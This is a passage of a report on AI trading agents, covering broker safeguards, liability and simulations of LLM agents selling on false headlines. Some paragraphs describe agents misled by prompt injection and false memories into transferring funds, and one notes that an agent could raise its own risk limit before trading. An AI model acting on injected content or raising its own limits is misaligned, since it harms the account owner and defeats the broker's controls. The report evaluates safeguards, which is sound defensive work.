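The approvals are also weaker than they appear. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says customers review each trade by default. According to Finder, that default applies to Robinhood's own agents, and Robinhood was still rolling out approvals for agents from other companies. Customers without the feature can tell an outside agent to ask before it trades, but that instruction doesn't block the agent from trading without approval. In Patlan and colleagues' benchmark, a similar instruction often failed to stop an agent with a false memory.

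Within months, Interactive Brokers loosened its requirement that customers approve every trade, which it had announced on 1 June 2026 (Interactive Brokers, 2026). Its *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* later offered autonomous trading to customers who had approved at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks. The company has since dropped the $100 minimum and now lets customers qualify by passing a 12-question test instead of making the trades.

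However, Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* rules out borrowed money, short selling and penny stocks, and the company also limits how quickly agents can submit orders. In the TradeTrap run that lost 61%, the agent kept selling shares it did not own, which the ban on short selling would have prevented.

These limits apply only if the agent uses the official connection. Interactive Brokers warns that an agent working through a web browser has full control of the account. Revoking an agent's access doesn't cancel its open orders, so a customer who wants to stop a bad trade has to cancel the order separately.

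A limit is a hard limit only if the agent cannot change it. *Safety & Disclosures*, from the broker NinjaTrader, states that a connected agent cannot move funds out but can change risk settings if it has the right permissions. If a false report led an agent with such permissions to attempt a large trade, the agent could raise its own limit first.

### Which safeguards would have limited the losses

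Published reports suggest that the simplest safeguard, a connection that cannot send money out, would have been the most effective. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools that let an agent simulate, place and cancel stock orders, but none for withdrawing money.

| Safeguard | AIXBT | Lobstar Wilde | Grok's wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power to send money out | Prevents the loss | Prevents the loss | Prevents the loss |
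| Cap on transfers | Reduces it | Reduces it to a few hundred dollars at most | Reduces it |
| Approval of each transfer | Works if the intruder cannot approve it too | Probably prevents it | Works only if someone manages the wallet |
| Separate account | Already kept the loss to one wallet | No help | No help |
| Alert after the transfer | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The cap would have to cover the daily total as well as each transfer, since AIXBT's attacker used two replies and could have queued more.

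A separate account limits losses only if the customer controls what goes into it. Pash put in $50,000, but most of what the agent gave away came from strangers. Interactive Brokers avoids a similar problem by letting customers fund the partition only with cash from their own account.

All three losses were transfers, so they are weak evidence of how well brokers protect customers from bad trades. A customer who is asked to approve an order can see that the agent would buy 200 shares, but not whether the report behind the order is true. Approval helps more with mistakes that are visible in the order itself, such as a wrong amount. The most active agents in DX Terminal Pro placed about 50 orders a day, and approving that many would be a burden for the customer.

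A ban on borrowing limits the loss from false news even if nobody notices that the news is false. Wang and Saxena's agent had $10,000 of the customer's money and could borrow another $10,000. Acting on false good news, it put about $16,000, or 80% of what it could spend, into one stock. Without borrowing, 80% would have been $8,000, so a 10% fall in the stock would have cost the customer about $800 instead of $1,600.

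The ban on penny stocks also helps, because small companies' share prices take less money to move, which makes false news about them more profitable. One of Robinhood's example requests asks an agent to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers" from news and industry reports. This is a reasonable request, but it directs the agent to the stocks where false stories are hardest to check.

### Who pays when an agent is wrong

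The brokers' terms leave trading losses with the customer. Robinhood states in its terms that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit outside agents, and that the customer assumes all risk for the agents' orders. According to Finder, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which protects customers of failed US brokers, covers up to $500,000 in missing assets, including up to $250,000 in cash, but not losses on investments.

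The case for this arrangement is that the customer chooses the agent, writes its instructions and decides how much money to give it, while the broker can't see most of what an outside agent reads. But only the broker can enforce a limit on orders that the agent can't get around, and brokers have less reason to offer such limits if customers bear every loss. The argument that the agent is someone else's product is also weaker when the broker supplies it, as Robinhood now does.

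A disclaimer does not settle which legal duties remain. In a letter on 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats asked the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes a broker's duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest. That rule applies when a broker recommends a trade or strategy to a retail customer, so it matters whether an agent's choices count as the broker's recommendations.

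The letter contains 13 questions. In one, the lawmakers asked whether the SEC has required or recommended approval procedures, transaction logs, or limits on funding, positions and order size. In another, they asked whether it has assessed the risk that agents will act on manipulated information, prompt injection or social media rumors. They also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in a 2023 proposal, which it had withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software.

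None of this binds a broker, because the letter only asks the SEC for answers by 31 July. A blog post of 13 August, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), found no public reply. Senator Warner (2026) had already written to the Treasury on 2 June, warning that unclear rules on AI agents put financial institutions and their customers at risk. He urged the Treasury to bring the interested parties together, but his letter does not create a rule either. In July, LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) described the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives, as still building their frameworks for AI.

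Some older rules apply to brokers whether a person or an agent sends the order. The SEC's market access rule, which Knight Capital broke in 2012, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear erroneous in price or size. This would block some of the most extreme errors, but not an ordinary purchase that an agent makes with a customer's own cash in response to a false headline.

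### What incident reports leave out

Public reports reveal only the failures that somebody noticed and chose to publicize. For a given period,

$$\text{reports} = N \times P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{failure}) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{noticed}),$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions that agents made. Only the left-hand side is known. If 1% of failures became public, three reports would mean about 300 failures, but nothing in the reports shows whether the share is 1% or 50%.

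Unreported failures are also likely to differ in kind from reported ones. Anyone can see a transfer on a public blockchain, and all three agents had a following on X, whereas only the customer and the companies involved can see a purchase in a private brokerage account. Even the customer may not notice the error if a slanted story makes an agent buy too much of a stock that then rises. The prominence of cryptocurrency transfers in the public record is therefore weak evidence that they are the most common failure.

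Even well-publicized losses can have disputed causes. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel* (2026) lists the Bankr loss among thefts that used compromised keys, although Bankr attributed it to prompt injection. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* describes the AIXBT loss as allegedly caused by fraudulent prompts, but the maintainer insisted that nobody had tricked the agent. Counts of incidents by cause would therefore differ between sources.

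Brokers could provide better evidence. According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, so the company could in principle publish how often the two differ. This would reveal some errors that lost no money. It would not reveal cases where an agent followed its instructions but acted on a false report, unless the record also included the news the agent had read. With an outside agent, the broker has the orders, but the AI provider may hold much of that record.

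## Many agents reacting to the same false headline

A broker's account limits restrict what one misled agent can do with its owner's money, but they do little to protect a stock's price if hundreds of agents read the same false headline and sell together. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena reviewed the safeguards in 15 published agent designs and then simulated a market full of agents that lack them.

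### What the published designs leave out

Two reviewers used a checklist of features that a paper might describe to rate each design on nine points, four about crashes and five about security. They gave no credit in 39 of the 60 ratings about crashes and full credit in none. No paper describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond, and none combines source checks with corroboration from other outlets.

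A paper can leave out a safeguard that the program has, so Wang and Saxena also examined the code of the seven designs with an official release. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked each release three times against the same checklist, and a script turned its findings into ratings. These ratings matched the ones from the papers in 39 of 63 cases. The code scored better in 21 cases and worse in three. If partly built features count as missing, 31 ratings match.

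Many of the better scores are not evidence of stronger defenses. Ten of the 21 are better because none of the releases can send an order to a broker, so a hijacked copy could do little harm. All three worse scores belong to QuantAgent, whose paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss (an order that sells once the price falls to a set level), but whose release contains neither. FinMem has a cautious mode that the released program never uses.

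No release enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In *TradingAgents*, the stop-loss is a number the model writes in its report, and no software acts on it. This matters little in a research prototype that cannot trade, but anyone who connects the code to a brokerage account has to add the limits or rely on the broker's.

### How three models reacted

Wang and Saxena next measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash would trade a position of 300 shares. Each model saw 108 market situations three times and could buy, sell or hold each time. The situations combined nine price changes over the previous five minutes (from −6% to +6%), three stocks, a position that was either new or 3% below its purchase price, and either no headline or an unsourced one saying that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

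They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table gives the share of answers in which the model sold.

| False report | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented accounting investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013, without Obama's name | At most 4% | 99% | 96% |
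| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | At most 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold in response to the invented investigation, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Luna was the most careful. It noted that the story needed confirmation in 307 of its 324 answers on the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report. But it sold every time in response to the Emulex release, which appeared to come from the company itself, so its caution offers little protection against a forged official document.

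Gemini's answers show how memory can distort a test like this. When the tweet named Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the story a hoax. Replacing the name with "the President" raised the share of cases in which it sold to 96%.

Without a headline, the models behaved very differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

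Luna and DeepSeek also sold in at least 20 of 27 cases when the headline instead reported a lowered profit forecast or a chief executive's resignation, even with a prompt that described analysts and a cautious risk manager. Wang and Saxena infer that a team ending in a single trader would react in the same way. That inference is too strong, because it rests on a single prompt that imitates a team, and in their own tests of real teams an aggregator stopped most false stories from changing the trade.

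### The Emulex press release

The oldest of the four hoaxes caused damage through human traders and older software. According to the SEC (2000), Mark Jakob, a former employee of the press release distributor Internet Wire, had bet that shares of the technology company Emulex would fall and was losing money. He emailed Internet Wire a false release in Emulex's name announcing an accounting investigation, the chief executive's resignation and a restatement of profits as losses.

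Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 a.m. on 25 August 2000. The crash began 43 minutes later, when a news service ran a headline based on the release. In the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million Emulex shares traded, the price fell by almost $61, and the company lost $2.2 billion in market value. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told the exchange that the release was false.

The stock closed at $105.75, so most of the fall was temporary, but investors who sold near the bottom did not recover their losses. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million and Jakob's profit at more than $240,000.

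A rule requiring two sources before selling might not have helped, because the news service had copied Internet Wire. Only a call to the company would have shown that the story was false.

### From one decision to a market

The simulated market trades one stock for an hour, one second at a time. The stock is always worth $100. Value traders buy when the price is below that and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares per second for each dollar of difference. If everyone else sells $s_t$ shares in a second, the price changes as follows:

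$$P_{t+1} = P_t + \lambda_t\,\bigl[80\,(100 - P_t) - s_t\bigr] + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, and $\lambda_t$ is how far one share moves the price. This impact starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when the price has been volatile, because buyers and sellers tend to withdraw from volatile markets.

Each agent owns 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, about how long *TradingAgents* takes to decide. The agents' decisions are spread over that interval. An agent buys or sells with the probabilities that Wang and Saxena measured for its model, and any sale is a single order for all its shares. Each agent receives the false headline with a probability of 14/15, the share of the reviewed designs that read news.

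The headline alone lowers the price by 0.1%. With DeepSeek agents in the market, the headline caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, the price crashed in every run, whichever of the three models the agents used. With 400 agents, the customers ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares.

The settings make it possible to see why so few agents are enough. Under steady selling, the price stops falling once value traders buy as fast as the others sell:

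$$100 - P = \frac{s}{80}.$$

| Seller | Shares per second | Fall by this formula | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program selling 120,000 shares in ten minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Program selling 220,000 shares in five minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | About 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The formula works for the steady programs but not for the agents, because the agents sell in blocks of 300 shares and several blocks sometimes land close together by chance. Each block moves a calm market by 12 cents and a volatile one by up to 60 cents, so a cluster can push the price well below the average. With 400 agents, even smooth selling would cause a crash, but with 200 it would lower the price by only about 3%, so the crashes with 200 agents depend on clustering.

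The result does not seem to come from looking up decisions in a table of measured probabilities. In a check, Luna made a separate live decision for every agent during the ten minutes after the headline, using the simulated prices. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400.

Someone who had already bet against the stock would profit from these sales without breaking into any agent. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation in which a program learned this kind of strategy through trial and error. It controlled posts on a social feed, misled a trader that followed the feed's sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

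### Crashes without an attacker

DeepSeek agents tend to sell losing positions, which can turn an ordinary price fall into a crash even without false news. The smaller selling program normally lowers the price by 2.6%, but it caused a crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents in the market.

The larger program, which Wang and Saxena sized to resemble the US flash crash of May 2010, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents. The fall was 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents. It stayed at 9.2% with Luna, which does not react to prices alone. Each model's behavior in a given situation is based on only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the fall with DeepSeek agents ranged from 15.8% to 18.1%.

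Agents can make the same trade without deliberately copying each other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that in Hansen and Lee's herding experiment, language models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. But agents that rely on their own information will still sell together if that information is the same headline. The same applies to slanted commentary, as in the market Ross and colleagues simulated, and to shared price data, as when DX Terminal Pro's agents rushed into a single memecoin.

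### Why the exchanges' pause did not start

US exchanges pause trading in a stock after a sudden price move, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). According to the LULD Operating Committee, the rule limits how far the price can move from its average over the previous five minutes. For large stocks, the limit is 5% above or below that average for most of the day. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

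With 200 or 400 agents, the false headline triggered no pause in any of 300 runs. The agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, so the average falls along with the price. Suppose a stock drops evenly from $100 to $92 in four minutes. Its average over the last five minutes is

$$\frac{1 \times 100 + 4 \times 96}{5} = \$96.80,$$

which puts the lower edge of the band at $91.96. The stock has lost 8% and is still, just barely, inside the band.

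Emulex shares fell much faster and for longer. In a long, steady decline, the five-minute average lags the price by two and a half minutes, so any fall of more than about 2% a minute would breach a 5% band. Emulex lost more than 3% of its starting price per minute, so a modern trading pause would probably have started well before the company's denial.

The simulated rule differs from the real one in ways that could change the finding of zero pauses. The real average updates only when it has moved by at least 1%, so it lags further behind a falling price. In the example, that could raise the lower edge of the band to about $92.90 and trigger a pause. But the simulated stock is thinly traded, and many such stocks have a 10% band, which would make a pause less likely.

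Pauses also do not stop agents from selling afterwards. In the larger crash, trading paused twice per run on average, but 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

### An order freeze and loss limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena then gave the agents three safeguards that act without the model's agreement:

- An order freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute.
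- Hard loss limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position.
- Corroboration blocks trades on a headline until a second source confirms it.

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False headline | Smaller selling program | Larger selling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
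| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Requiring corroboration from a second source worked perfectly against the false headline only because no other source ever repeated it. If the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in at least 88% of runs. The check also gave no protection against falling prices, which are real.

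The loss limits stopped the agents from making the larger crash worse, but 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because agents sold before they had lost anything. The freeze worked in all three cases. It triggers after the first few sales, while most other agents are still waiting for output from their models.

A loss limit has to stop the agent from trading without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of automatic sales triggered the next. The collapse was that large partly because of how the simulation sets prices. If all 400 agents sold at once, its formula would take $48 off the price even in a calm market, whereas in a real market a fall that large would probably attract new buyers and trigger a trading pause. The chain reaction itself is plausible, and the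 order freeze did not prevent it because stop-loss sales bypass the freeze.

In each run, either all the agents had the freeze and the loss limits or none did. In practice, some operators would add them and others would not. Two hundred unprotected agents are enough to crash this market, so protecting three quarters of 800 agents would not prevent a crash. It would still help the protected customers, who would own their shares when the price recovered. A broker could do more to prevent a crash by applying the freeze to every agent on its platform.

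### What the limits cost

A freeze could hurt customers when bad news is true, by keeping them in a stock whose value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the stock's true value by 8%. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their customers ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who had held on. With the freeze and the loss limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value, so these safeguards saved customers money even though the news was true.

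This result is partly built into the simulation. The value traders always know the stock's true value, and after a sudden drop they would close 98% of the gap in about two minutes. The agents' first orders arrive after four minutes, when selling can only make their losses worse. A freeze could hurt an agent fast enough to sell within seconds. It could also hurt the owner of a stock that keeps falling for days during a real scandal, since an 8% drop is enough to trip every agent's 3% loss limit. Somebody then has to decide when the agent may trade again, and the one-hour simulation does not cover that decision.

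The freeze also causes false alarms. In a quiet hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, which meant about 24 minutes without new orders for Gemini. The freeze starts when the price falls by three times its usual variation over a minute. With the simulation's settings, that is at most about 23 cents on a $100 stock, and two agents selling in quick succession can move the price that far. Raising the trigger to five times the usual variation cut the false alarms to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini, and the deepest falls stayed within 1.5 percentage points of those without agents.

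Real markets would probably produce more false alarms than the simulation, because real prices jump more often. The simulated noise follows a normal distribution, in which extreme moves are very rare.

The position cap had a drawback too. With both safeguards, Gemini agents traded 4.1% of their holdings in a quiet hour, down from 9.8%, because the 300-share cap kept them from buying more. Doubling the cap restored their trading and barely changed the protection.

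### Do the crashes depend on identical agents?

Mixing the three models made almost no difference to the headline crash. It still happened in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in all runs with 400, because all three models sell on this headline. Mixing helped more against the larger selling program, reducing the fall from 17.3% to 12.8%, because a third of the agents were now Luna.

Giving the agents different instructions had a larger effect. Wang and Saxena wrote five investor personalities, including a long-term saver and a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the share of headline runs that crashed fell from 92% to 4%, because the savers and value investors often held. With 400 DeepSeek agents, every run still crashed. With 400 Luna agents, the personalities deepened the larger crash from 9.2% to 12.7%, because some agents were now trend followers, which sell when prices fall.

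*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) finds a similar pattern for the whole market in a separate simulation of AI wealth managers. Spreading customers across more model providers did not reduce the worst market-wide falls. Varying the automatic risk rules, spreading trades over several days and adding a brake on the agents' total trading cut those falls by 63%. Kohli explains that different opinions mostly move money between stocks, while shared rules make everyone sell stocks at once. The finding about providers therefore should not be applied to a false headline about one company, where a shared opinion causes the selling.

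### Order size, timing and market depth

Smaller orders help, as expected given how much clustering matters. When 200 agents each split their sale into smaller orders, the headline crashed the market in 13% to 17% of runs with two orders each and in none with four. But with 400 agents, the market crashed in every run even with four orders each, as expected from the formula for steady selling.

The damage also depends on how often agents make decisions. Real agents don't all decide every 240 seconds. When each agent had its own interval between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. An agent that trades once a day would play no part in a crash that lasts a few minutes. Faster agents do more damage because they sell more before value traders can respond. When they made a decision every 60 seconds, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the larger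 crash to 35.9%.

The simulated stock is also easy to move. Selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, the number of agents needed to make a crash nearly certain grows in proportion, from 300 to 600, 1,500 and 3,000. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that Robinhood had reported by September 2026.

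That comparison overstates the risk, because all 1,500 accounts would have to hold $30,000 of the same stock and react to the headline within minutes. If each account held $3,000, it would take 15,000 of them to sell the same amount. Small companies are more realistic targets.

The simulation leaves out other investors' everyday buying and selling, so it cannot show what share of trading would have to come from agents to produce the effect it simulates. Kohli estimates that the worst market-wide falls grow roughly with the square root of the agents' share of the market, so doubling that share would deepen them by about 40%. Kohli also estimates that the 2020 crash would have been about 8.6 percentage points deeper if such agents had held 10% of the market. Both estimates come from automatic selling rules in a model of the whole market, so they are weak evidence of how one stock would react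 to one false story.

The simulation's least realistic assumption may be that value traders always know what the stock is worth. Halving the number of these traders made 200 agents enough to crash the market in every run, and doubling it prevented every crash with 200 agents. On the morning of the Emulex hoax, human investors could not tell whether the company was worth half as much as the day before. If buyers wait to buy until they know, as many probably did then, fewer agents could cause a crash than the simulation suggests.
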